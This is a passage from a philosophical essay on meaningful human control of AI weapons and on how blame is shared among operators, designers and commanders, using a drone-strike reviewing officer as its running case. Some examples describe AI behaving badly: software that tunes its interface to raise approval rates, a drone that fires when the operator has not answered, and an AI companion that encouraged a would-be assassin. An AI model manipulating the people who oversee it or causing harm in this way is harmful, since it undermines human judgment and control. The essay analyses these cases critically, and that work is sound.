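Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the general debate about responsibility. They treat guidance control as a promising starting point, and so assume that people can be in control without having chosen their own character. Strawson would reject that assumption for the kind of responsibility he has in mind, and their account does not refute him. It can show whether a way of stopping the regress that works for one mind also works for a chain of people and machines.

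Fischer and Ravizza studied decision processes inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on a theory in cognitive science that the mind extends into the tools people use, and treat software and weapons as parts of the process by which people act. On this view, the officer, the screen and the software that recommends strikes form one decision-making system.

### Tracking

The tracking condition comes from the requirement that a decision process respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven restate this requirement using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that people know something only if their belief would change with the facts. Suppose you see Federer serving for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. He does win that day, but you were watching the previous year's final, which the broadcaster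 put on when it started to rain. Your belief is true and well grounded, but you would have believed it even if he had lost that day.

A classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs had a similar defect. It labelled new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to label pictures correctly whatever the background. Likewise, an officer who approves nearly every recommendation could have an excellent record as long as nearly all of them are sound.

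A system under meaningful human control must track the facts and also track and act on people's moral reasons. Tracking the facts means that the officer would believe there were children in the house if and only if there were. If the supposed children turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the moral reasons change, and the system's behaviour should be able to change too. The full condition requires a decision-making system to respond demonstrably and verifiably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or machinery separate people from the result.

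The system doesn't have to be infallible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let designers set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose and make the task easier by changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still meet the condition on roads that keep cyclists in a separate lane.

### Whose reasons count?

The condition requires a system to follow human reasons, but they can be those of designers, programmers or legislators rather than the operator's. This is often sensible, since we want a self-driving car to obey traffic laws even when its passenger wants to run a red light. But it also means a system could be under meaningful human control while its operator controls very little.

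The screen that adjusts itself until the officer approves 95 per cent of strikes responds very well to the aims of whoever set that approval rate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander deliberately uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. They count the tracking condition as satisfied because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. By the same reasoning, the adjusting screen could satisfy it too. And if the commander's reasons can count, the same question arises about the minister who influenced the commander.

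Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the condition is ambiguous between two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative reason. Earlier writers on meaningful human control described systems that track people's intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons.

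Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake and uses hypnosis to explain why. Hypnotised people still act on beliefs and desires, so they have motivating reasons. But they lack the ability to act on good reasons, which is why they aren't responsible under theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. If meaningful human control is plausible because of those theories, it must require systems to track normative reasons as well.

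On this reading, the adjusting screen fails. When a faulty sensor makes half the recommendations unsound, there are good reasons to refuse them, but the screen makes refusing harder. The unlawful weapon seems to fail too, though the commander is obviously to blame for the attack. We can explain the blame by treating the commander as part of the system. The commander could have recognised the reasons against the attack and left the weapon switched off, so the system as a whole could respond to those reasons.

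This reading also makes tracking independent of where people's values came from. The presence of children in the house counts against the strike no matter who taught the officer to care about children. To find out whether the system tracks that reason, the army has to test the officer and the software together, but it doesn't need to know who taught the officer.

However, responding to good reasons is not enough to make control human. A machine that always recognised civilians and held its fire could track the right reasons with nobody in charge. Veluwenkamp raises a related problem for using tracking to find out who is responsible. According to classical utilitarianism, a moral reason for one person is a reason for everyone in the same circumstances. If that is right, no separate set of reasons belongs to the operator and not to the designer, so we cannot use the reasons a system follows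 to tell which of the two is responsible.

He sees three possible solutions. Defenders of the account could reject moral theories like utilitarianism, or they could return to motivating reasons and find other support for the account. The third, which he prefers, is to say that tracking concerns only how well the system responds to reasons and facts, while tracing alone determines who is responsible. This is the most attractive option, but the case against the regress of responsibility then depends entirely on tracing.

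### Tracing

Philosophers already used the idea of tracing for single individuals. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to anything by the time of the crash, but we can trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the trail would lead to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to groups of people who design, deploy and use a machine. Their second condition is that at least one person involved in the system's design or use must meet two requirements:

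1. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of the system's effects and their own role.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers know the software's weaknesses but think only the commanders are answerable for its use. The commanders accept that they are answerable, but poor training has led them to overestimate the software. Everybody means well, and between them they know everything they need to, but there is a responsibility gap because no one person meets both.

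Meaningful human control is hard to achieve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous drone. The list includes whether the drone can comply with the law on that particular battlefield, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether an enemy could take it over. An official procedure can require a general to assess all this, but the general may still be unable to do so.

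Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that people can control an attack from a distance in space and time, provided that somebody further back, such as a commander or designer, has the required understanding. An army could therefore satisfy the condition even if the reviewing officer understood almost nothing. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, insist instead that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

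The regress argument applies to tracing because this suitable person was shaped as well. Tracing can still end with them, since it requires them to have understanding, however they came to have it. Strawson would say that their understanding cannot make them deserve to suffer. But the second requirement covers only legitimate moral reactions, and Pereboom accepts some of these, such as demanding an explanation or protesting. Tracing can therefore identify someone who is answerable even if nobody has basic desert.

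### A manipulated human in the chain

It is less clear that tracing excludes someone whom others have manipulated. Fischer and Ravizza require that the decision process be the agent's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this requirement separates responsible action from the results of brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging. But when they turn it into tracing, they keep only versions of its first two conditions, that people see their effects on the world and see that others may hold them to account. They leave out the third, that these beliefs rest on evidence in an appropriate way. They then mention manipulation only when they liken a system that nobody properly understands to a manipulated person.

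Suppose psychologists replaced the officer's values overnight, as they replaced Sally's. The officer wakes up indifferent to civilian deaths, but still knows exactly what the software can do and expects the relatives of its victims to be angry. This officer meets both requirements. The officer's indifference doesn't rule out the "proper moral understanding" that the condition also mentions, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that phrase in terms of the two requirements, and people can know that others may rightly blame them without caring about it.

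Restoring the missing third condition would not exclude this officer, because the psychologists changed only the officer's values, and the officer's belief in being answerable rests on years of ordinary experience. It would help if somebody had implanted that belief. To exclude this officer, tracing would need a further condition like Mele's, that the values the person acts from have not been recently and radically replaced without their consent. A normal upbringing would meet this condition, since it is slow and does not replace values that the child was already responsible for having, so adding the condition wouldn't restart the regress.

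A milder hidden influence, such as a layout that keeps the officer from noticing a warning, would also pass this extra condition. But we can detect it with the tracking condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include human operators and their interfaces in the system that has to respond to reasons. If a warning about a family would make no difference to the verdict because it is on the second screen, the system does not track that reason, however sincere and well-trained the officer is.

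Another difficulty is that tracing requires only one suitable human. A commander who manipulated the officer may understand the software perfectly and expect to be held accountable for its effects, in which case tracing succeeds and leads to the commander. The commander may be the right person to hold responsible, but anyone who relied on the officer for an independent opinion did not get one. If an institution presents someone's approval as a safeguard, that person should also have to meet the conditions.

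### Four properties that engineers can check

Tracking and tracing don't tell engineers much about what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore propose four more practical properties:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where it can work and where it ought to be used, and it stays within those limits.
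2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
3. The people have enough ability and authority to control the system to be able to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does with the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property separates what a tool can do from what people ought to do with it. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that isn't an acceptable use. The limits on strike software might exclude cities even if its sensors work there. The second property fails, for example, if a driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software treats the driver as in charge.

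The third is the most useful against the practice of keeping an operator merely to have someone to blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability, which includes skill, information, tools and time. A manager may have the final say over whom a company hires, but has little ability to control the outcome if they sign off an AI's recommendations without assessing the candidates. Similarly, the reviewing officer has the authority to refuse but can make little use of it when the tempo leaves no time to look at the footage. The army must then slow the tempo or stop holding the officer responsible for errors that only a slower review could have caught.

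The fourth property requires forward and backward links between human decisions and their outcomes. People who make a morally significant decision about a system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Investigators should later be able to identify the human decisions that led to an outcome, which requires records of design, use and policy decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may demand more than the original tracing condition, but think nobody can inspect the tracing without it.

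Such records would help expose hidden influences. Investigators could learn who put "approve" at the top of the screen and whether anyone had tested the effect of placing it there. The records wouldn't show why the officer respects rank, but they only have to cover decisions about the system. This gives investigators a practical place to stop tracing influences, though it doesn't prove that the people who made those decisions were ultimately responsible for their own characters.

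### Does the technology shape its own controllers?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that operators of AI weapons can have the control that these accounts require. She argues that weapons are not neutral tools, because technologies shape what people pay attention to, what they aim for and how they think about right and wrong. The operator is one element in a network of sensors, software and other people, and the network influences the judgment that is supposed to control it.

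She describes three limits on this judgment. The first is cognitive. People tend to reason quickly and automatically when they work with computers, which suppresses doubt and leads them to ignore missing evidence. They also credit opaque machines with intentions and expertise.

The second limit concerns knowledge. An AI system can use only what people or sensors have turned into data, and it may classify things by irrelevant features, as the wolf classifier did. Schwarz compares a recommendation from such a system with an order from a human commander. The operator probably knows something about the commander's background and prejudices and may realise that an order reflects them, but would find it much harder to suspect bias in software.

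The third limit is time. Some defensive weapons complete their task within a few seconds, and predictive and recommendation software creates a sense of urgency even when no quick decision is needed. Schwarz takes Fischer and Ravizza to require that moral agents be free of undue influence. If the system sets the pace and frames the choice, the operator's moral judgment may not be fully their own. She also fears that people will lose the ability to make moral decisions if machines prepare those decisions for them.

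The best reply is to accept most of these observations. Technology does shape its users, but so do language, training and colleagues, and shaping someone's judgment isn't the same as controlling or destroying it. Control depends on whether the operator can still recognise good reasons and act on them. The limits Schwarz describes vary between systems and are measurable. A system that gives the operator two seconds and no way of checking the data does not meet the conditions, and the army shouldn't claim that it does. A system that gives the operator ten minutes, the original footage and a list of the software's known errors may well meet them.

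Schwarz partly anticipates this reply. She concedes that training and long experience with a system might overcome the cognitive limits, but points out that frequent software updates may prevent operators from learning how it behaves. That is a good reason to retest operators after each update. A harder problem is that operators may be unable to detect that the system has distorted their judgment, since they would have to use the same judgment to look for the distortion. Other people can detect it, for example by giving the operators test cases with known answers. Her argument is most convincing about weapons whose main advantage is speed, because slowing them down enough for anyone to think would remove that advantage.

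She also accepts that meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept, because it can secure a minimum of human involvement. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a shorter version of the argument on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns against confusing this legal concept with the actual ability to make moral decisions. The warning is justified, because a state could comply with a rule that requires a human to approve each attack while leaving that human unable to judge any of them.

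### Setting and achieving goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin and colleagues define control differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever we do. Someone who sets out to win the lottery isn't in control either, even if they win. To be in control, one must also be able to drop goals and set new ones, notice and respond to what is happening, cope with disturbances, and keep lower-level goals in line with higher ones.

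Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to somebody and a level. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time, while its driver controls how the truck takes a corner. A shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without directing each sheep. Sometimes one party can also gain control without another losing it. This counts against the exclusion premise of the controller regress, according to which a higher controller leaves no control for anyone lower down. The commander can control how many cases officers review, and the officer can control whether to strike this particular house.

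Dennett's definition does not cover where a controller's wants come from. Chin and colleagues include the setting of goals, which seems to reintroduce the regress, since a person's goals depend on values that others helped to form. They acknowledge that people have not always consciously chosen the beliefs and values behind their high-level goals. But they say that an individual's goals, however much society has shaped them, are "ultimately ratified within a single locus of agency", which presumably means that the person adopts them.

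They don't explain what this ratification involves. If it meant choosing goals by standards that one had also chosen, the regress would return. But their definition requires only that people can set goals now, and revise them when they prove unattainable or conflict with something more important. An officer who notices that clearing the queue conflicts with sparing civilians, and stops trying to clear it, has this ability whatever their childhood was like. An army that forced the officer to meet a fixed approval rate would take away some of this ability.

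The definition is harder to apply to influences that change a person's goals without their noticing. Chin and colleagues describe Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021, aged 19, took a crossbow to the British Queen's residence, intending to kill her, after an AI companion encouraged him. They point out that such a change in goals can feel to the person like a genuine change in what they want. They classify it as a loss of control if the new goals conflict with the person's higher-level goals or ideals, and recommend regular periods of reflection without AI.

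This works as long as some of the person's old ideals survive and conflict with the new goals, but none of Sally's did. When she set out to kill George, her goal was attainable and fitted all her values, and she achieved it. By this definition she was in control, at least of that goal. Adding goal-setting therefore doesn't make the definition vulnerable to the regress, but it doesn't exclude radical manipulation either. To exclude it, the definition would need the same kind of condition about a person's history that tracing needs.

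### What the rules demand

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) deals most directly, among existing rules on human oversight, with influences on the operator. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may have automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

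These duties resemble the third property proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, since they require ability as well as authority. Their weakness is that they require awareness of automation bias, which may not remove the bias. Under the Act, the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

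Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm may fall on someone other than the person manipulated, so the ban could cover software that manipulated an official into wrongly refusing a family's benefits. It probably wouldn't cover an order of buttons that made approval slightly more likely, and it doesn't cover a manager who sets too fast a pace.

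The Act does not protect the reviewing officer, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, but it calls for training, interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These measures could reduce some hidden influences, but the directive neither prohibits manipulating operators nor limits how strongly a recommendation may steer them.

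According to Schwarz, the US Army wants ATLAS, a project for ground vehicles, to make acquiring, identifying and engaging targets three times as fast. The Army stresses that it cannot fire. The system gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, and does not determine whether any of them is hostile. A human still decides whether to fire, but the software has already influenced which objects that person considers.

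International rules are further off. In November 2026, a conference of the 128 states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). That leaves time to add the operator's working conditions to the talks, such as a minimum review time and tests of how the interface affects decisions.

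## How responsibility is shared between operators and those who influence them

If a treaty set minimum review times and required tests of interfaces, commanders and designers would have duties of their own. They might then deserve some blame for a wrongful strike, but that need not reduce the operator's blame. The regress argument gets much of its appeal from the natural assumption that blaming someone further up the chain relieves the person below. On that assumption, the officer's blame passes to the designer, then to whoever trained the designer, and so on until nobody has any left.

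### Is there a fixed amount of responsibility?

According to the zero-sum view, there is a fixed amount of responsibility for any outcome, so one person can have more only if others have less. It is the counterpart of the exclusion premise about control. De Marco and Cyr cite the philosophers Alex Kaiserman and Carolina Sartorio, who argue against the zero-sum view. Kaiserman calls it the "pie fallacy", because people imagine cutting responsibility into slices.

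His argument starts with an assassin who shoots a man dead. In a second version, another assassin, acting independently, fires an equally deadly bullet that strikes at the same moment. The first assassin acts exactly as before, with the same knowledge and intention, and his bullet is still enough to kill. It is hard to see why he should now be only half as responsible. Both assassins are fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely so. Frankfurt reached the same conclusion about two people who flick separate switches for one light.

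In a third case, the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Kaiserman thinks each assassin is then less responsible for the death, since his shot only contributed to it. But the responsibility the first assassin loses does not pass to the second. If the second gun had instead gone off by accident on a shelf, the first assassin would be just as responsible as when both assassins fire, and nobody would bear the remaining responsibility. For Kaiserman, a person's responsibility depends on how much their action contributed, how far they were responding to reasons, and what they could have foreseen. Other people can affect these things, for instance by drugging someone, but the drugged person has an excuse because they lost control, not because the other person is guilty.

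Some would not reduce responsibility even in the third case. The essay *who is responsible* describes a "radical solution" for two people who plan a killing together. Under this solution, each partner's contribution counts as background to the other's, like gravity when someone pushes a victim off a cliff, and both are fully responsible.

Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, denies that one cause can contribute more than another. She imagines a dish made with black beans and cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish, but any other beans would have done. There is only a little cilantro, but no other herb could replace it. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, the cilantro comes closer to being necessary, and Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributes more. If she is right, an inquiry into the strike has to divide the blame by other differences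 between the officer and the designer, such as what they knew and intended, because neither can have caused the strike more than the other.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed measuring a person's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on what that person did. If a motion passes by 5 votes to 4, every supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If it passes by 9 to 0, four others would have to switch sides before a given supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/5.

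Suppose an army let any one of five officers approve a strike, and all five approved it. By this measure, each would score 1/5, and the army could lower everyone's score by adding more officers whose approval it didn't need. It seems strange that this could reduce anyone's guilt. Kaiserman also points out that a lone supporter who wins by 1 to 0 gets the same score as each supporter in a vote of 100 to 99, although responsibility may seem more spread out in the larger vote. He suspects that the pie fallacy explains both this impression and the measure's appeal.

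The designer, the commander and the trainer might each say that the strike would have happened without them. Sartorio (2023) discusses people who, without coordinating, make a difference together although none makes a difference alone. They seem clearly responsible for the result, even though it is hard to explain their responsibility by what each of them caused. So "it would have happened anyway" is a weak excuse when everyone involved can use it.

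The law sometimes holds a second person guilty without reducing the guilt of the first. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, quotes a British Act of 1861 that makes anyone who helps with or procures a serious offence liable to the same trial and punishment as the principal offender. He wants to abolish accomplice liability, but the Act shows that lawmakers need not think of guilt as a fixed sum. With compensation, if the relatives lose a house worth £100,000, whatever the contractor pays towards it reduces what the army must pay. People may find the zero-sum view of responsibility plausible partly because it is roughly true of compensation.

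### Following the trail back

A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier decision to drink. Someone who causes harm through ignorance can be responsible in the same way. A doctor who skips a training session on a dangerous drug may later not know that a prescription is risky, but is still responsible for the harm, because anyone could foresee that missing the session might hurt patients. In both cases, the responsibility comes from an earlier decision by the same person.

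If a stranger has tampered with a car's brakes, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace responsibility for the crash to the stranger and not the driver. But the driver would have the same excuse if the brakes had failed because of an undetectable flaw in the metal, so the stranger's guilt is not what excuses the driver. If the driver was also drunk and reacted too slowly, both may be responsible.

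The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a harder case. A captain holding several prisoners tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one to be shot. If Jim refuses, the captain will have them all shot. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report, Frances Kamm holds that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, not to Jim, because the threat originates with the captain, who left Jim with only terrible options.

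Kaiserman would say this excuses Jim too completely. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill ten people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Suppose a villain set the trolley rolling to get the bystander to kill that one person. The bystander has the same reasons to divert it as if it had broken loose by accident. If the villain's plan removed the bystander's responsibility, the bystander should not be responsible in the accident case either, and then nobody would be responsible for diverting the trolley. Kaiserman prefers to say that the bystander is responsible in both cases and may deserve praise.

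The same seems true of Jim. If he selects a prisoner out of spite, he is clearly responsible for that prisoner dying rather than another. If he selects one at random to save the rest, he is responsible for taking part but may not deserve any blame. Kamm can still be right that only the captain is to blame for the fact that anyone dies. The reviewing officer usually doesn't face Jim's dilemma, because refusing the strike would spare the family and nobody is threatening to kill more people in response.

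### The duty to check beforehand

Sometimes people get stuck in a bad situation they could have foreseen. Van den Hoven uses the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In an emergency, the pilot normally lets the system steer, because there is only a split second to act. But the pilot may override it in some cases, such as when the pilot of the other plane is obviously overriding theirs. If the system prevents this, the pilot can do nothing at that moment. Before the flight, however, the pilot had a duty to check that the system would let them do what they ought to do, or to have someone else check. A pilot who could have done so and didn't may be responsible for the collision.

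No pilot can check everything personally, so pilots have to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of these people fails and the pilot is not at fault, responsibility falls on that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult for users.

The officer seems to have met this duty if they have made the checks that the army gave them the time and information to make, have reported any faults, and have no good reason to distrust what others have told them. Before the first shift, the officer can open both screens, try the "refuse" button and ask whether anyone has tested the software, but cannot repeat the contractor's tests. If an inspector wrongly certified that every warning appears on the first screen, or a trainer taught officers that the second screen held only technical details, that person is responsible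 for the mistake.

Such assurances no longer excuse an operator who learns that they are wrong. If an officer discovers on Tuesday that some warnings appear only on the second screen, Monday's training no longer excuses an approval on Wednesday. Reporting the fault isn't enough if the officer could also open the second screen before each approval.

### When nobody seems responsible

In some cases, there may be nobody for the trail to lead to. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous drone whose commander has ordered it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It wrongly identifies some surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets and bombs them. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap by three conditions:

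1. Something that can act, but cannot be morally responsible, does a certain thing.
2. Nobody is responsible for it.
3. If a human being had done it, that person would have been responsible.

The first condition excludes floods and landslides, which also kill people without anyone being responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over some machines to take responsibility for what they do. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that blaming military personnel for an autonomous weapon's attacks would mean holding them responsible for decisions they did not control.

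Himmelreich replies that commanders do have the relevant control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if they gave it, and in none of them if they didn't. The commander controls whether there is a risk of a bombing like this one, but not whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have identified them correctly.

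Suppose the drone makes a fatal mistake on 1 mission in 100, independently each time. Nobody can know which mission will go wrong, but a commander who orders 100 missions instead of none raises the chance of at least one fatal mistake from zero to 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). We hold drunk drivers responsible for similar reasons, although they do not choose whom they hit.

This is a good answer to the claim that commanders lack control, but it doesn't close every responsibility gap. Himmelreich applies it only to commanders who could have chosen not to deploy the drone, and he leaves aside what they knew. Suppose the manufacturer had assured the commander that the drone made one mistake in a million missions. The commander would control the risk but have an excuse for underestimating it. The manufacturer's responsibility would then depend on what it knew. If it had tested the drone carefully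 and could not have foreseen the fault, perhaps nobody would be to blame.

Someone could still have to answer for the deaths. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents that take many small actions on their own, such as answering a research leader's email and scheduling her meetings. She can't review every action without losing the benefit of having the agent, so she sets rules in advance and inspects the results afterwards. Baum and colleagues hold that if the agent causes harm, she is answerable for it even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions.

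They distinguish failures in specifying the rules, translating them for the agent, getting the agent to comply, and inspecting what it did, because a different party may be responsible for each. If the operator forgot to tell the agent that unpublished research is confidential, she should explain why. If the agent ignored a clear rule, the developer probably has more to explain than she does.

On this view, the drone's commander would have to explain the decision to deploy it even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. There might still be no one to blame, but that is not obviously a problem, since it would be unfair to blame anyone if everyone had taken reasonable care.

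### Blaming the nearest human

Institutions can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone too quickly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure they could hardly affect. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Operators may even accept this blame. In Faas and colleagues' study, people who supervised a simulated drone felt partly responsible for a crash that nobody could have prevented.

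In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) describes a planned air strike. Before take-off, people other than the pilot select a military compound, estimate the risk to civilians and supply the coordinates. Cloud and heavy rain hide the compound from the pilot, who flies to within range, authorises the release when the computer prompts it, and leaves the bomb to guide itself by GPS. Umbrello concludes that the pilot lacks meaningful control and that we should look at the military organisation as a whole. If civilians die because the planners overlooked a dormitory, the planners are responsible for that error, and the pilot is responsible for carrying out the strike on their word, though relying on it may have been reasonable.

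The operator plays an even smaller part in the attack in a scenario that Lena Trabucco describes for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. A Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote location, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and prompts the operator for permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. The drone fires two seconds later without an answer, and six noncombatants die. Afterwards, the public argues about whether the operator had meaningful control.

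Trabucco thinks this is the wrong question because it leaves out the developers who set the limits of the drone's behaviour and the campaign planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas. The reviewing officer at least approved a strike, whereas this operator approved nothing. The operator could be blamed only for not refusing in time, and only if they had enough time to reach a judgment and knew that the drone would strike unless they refused.

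A more important decision was to let the drone fire if the operator didn't answer in time. Whoever made that decision could have had the drone hold its fire instead, and could foresee that some operators would still be thinking when the time ran out. Trabucco is reluctant to require human approval for every attack, because that would sacrifice the speed that makes such weapons useful. An army that accepts this argument also accepts the risk, and should not pass the blame to the operator.

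She also points out that an operator may react differently to a 95 per cent probability that the target is an enemy than to a 5 per cent probability that it is not. Both figures give the same information, so whoever chooses which one to display can influence the operator without lying.

### Four versions of the officer's case

Suppose first that the reviewing officer's screen has a poor layout that was not meant to deceive. The designer moved the warnings to the second screen to reduce clutter and never tested whether officers would miss them. Trainers told the officer, in good faith, that everything important was on the first screen. The designer is responsible for the careless layout and, because the danger was foreseeable, for the deaths it helped to cause. The official who bought the software without having it tested is also responsible. The officer should explain the approval but does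 not deserve blame for missing a warning they had no reason to look for. Fischer and Ravizza might still say that the officer had guidance control, but they could excuse the approval because the officer did not know about the warning.

Suppose the contractor's fee rises with each approval, so it secretly tries forty layouts and keeps the one on which officers approve the most strikes. The contractor has manipulated the officer and is fully responsible for the foreseeable deaths that result. If the layout hid the warning, the officer has the same excuse as with the honest layout. But if the officer saw the warning and the layout only made approval a little more tempting, the officer is fully responsible too, as Carl is for his snacks.

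Robyn Waller would disagree, because she thinks people deserve less blame for what someone else intended and brought about. De Marco and Cyr note that views like hers need not treat responsibility as zero-sum. To keep zero-sum thinking from influencing our reaction, philosophers sometimes stipulate that the manipulator does not meet the usual conditions for responsibility. We can do the same here by supposing that software found the layout through trial and error after someone innocently told it to reduce delays. Nobody would then have taken over the officer's responsibility, but the officer would have seen the same screen and had the same reasons to refuse. It is hard to believe the officer would be any more to blame than in the original case.

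In a third version, the officer knows about the bias. Tests have shown that this officer misses most warnings on the second screen, so the army provides a checklist and enough time to use it. The officer finds the checklist tedious and stops using it. Even if the officer could no longer notice the warning by the night of the strike, they are responsible for the approval, just as the drunk driver is responsible for the crash. A commander who saw the same test results and left the warnings where they were is also responsible, and the officer's negligence doesn't reduce that responsibility.

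Neil Levy would object that it was partly luck whether the officer had the patience to keep using the checklist. The officer would have a different excuse if the commander had set a pace too fast for using the checklist. The officer would then have known about the bias but could have done little about it except refuse the strikes they could not review properly.

Finally, suppose the screen is excellent and the officer sees the warning, but approves the strike because of values learned from their parents, who taught that hesitation is cowardice and that foreigners' lives matter little. Most compatibilists would hold the officer responsible for the deaths, provided the officer can still understand why killing a family is wrong. The parents are responsible for teaching contempt, but hardly for a strike they could neither foresee nor prevent. Recruiters who knew about the officer's attitudes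 and assigned the officer to this post bear more responsibility for the strike than the parents do. Wolf would at least partly excuse an officer whose upbringing had destroyed the ability to see what was wrong. Strawson would deny that the officer is ultimately responsible in any of the four versions.

### How far back to go

Investigators cannot trace influences back indefinitely. A practical rule is to go back only as far as people who knew, or should have known, about an influence and could have changed it. This includes the careless designer, the dishonest contractor and the commander who ignored the test results, but not remote ancestors, who knew nothing about the software and could not have changed it.

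The rule as it stands covers the parents who taught contempt for foreigners, because they knew what they were teaching and could have stopped. To exclude them from an inquiry into the strike, the rule must also require that people knew, or should have known, that their influence could distort decisions of this kind. Few parents could foresee that their child would review drone strikes, but an army instructor who taught the same contempt to future reviewing officers could foresee that it might distort their decisions.

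Investigators also shouldn't stop at the first innocent person they find. The designer may have acted in good faith on instructions from a manager who had seen evidence that the layout hid warnings. Others may have been able to do only a little. A junior programmer who noticed the problem but didn't report it is responsible for keeping quiet, but not for the layout, which they had no authority to fix.

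The words "should have known" are meant to stop institutions from benefiting from their own ignorance. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open, and nearly 200 people died. Prosecutors charged several people from the company with manslaughter, but the cases collapsed. Ferries had sailed with open doors before, but communication in the company was so poor that prosecutors could not prove the defendants knew. A rule that covered only what people knew would reward a company for keeping its managers uninformed. The wider rule lets investigators ask who should have made sure that reports of open doors reached the managers. It is still difficult to say how much a manager ought to find out, and it depends on their position and how serious the danger is.

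Even with these changes, the rule only identifies people whose conduct investigators should examine. Identifying someone else doesn't clear the officer. In Sally's case, the rule would lead investigators to the psychologists who replaced her values, but she has an excuse because of what they did to her, whether or not investigators find them.

The rule does not resolve the sceptic's objection either. The designer who failed to test the layout may have been careless because of an upbringing and temperament they did not choose. If determinism is true, Pereboom would excuse the designer for the same reason he excuses Plum. The rule stops tracing responsibility at the designer because the designer was in a position to fix the layout, but being in that position does not show that the designer deserves to suffer for failing to fix it.

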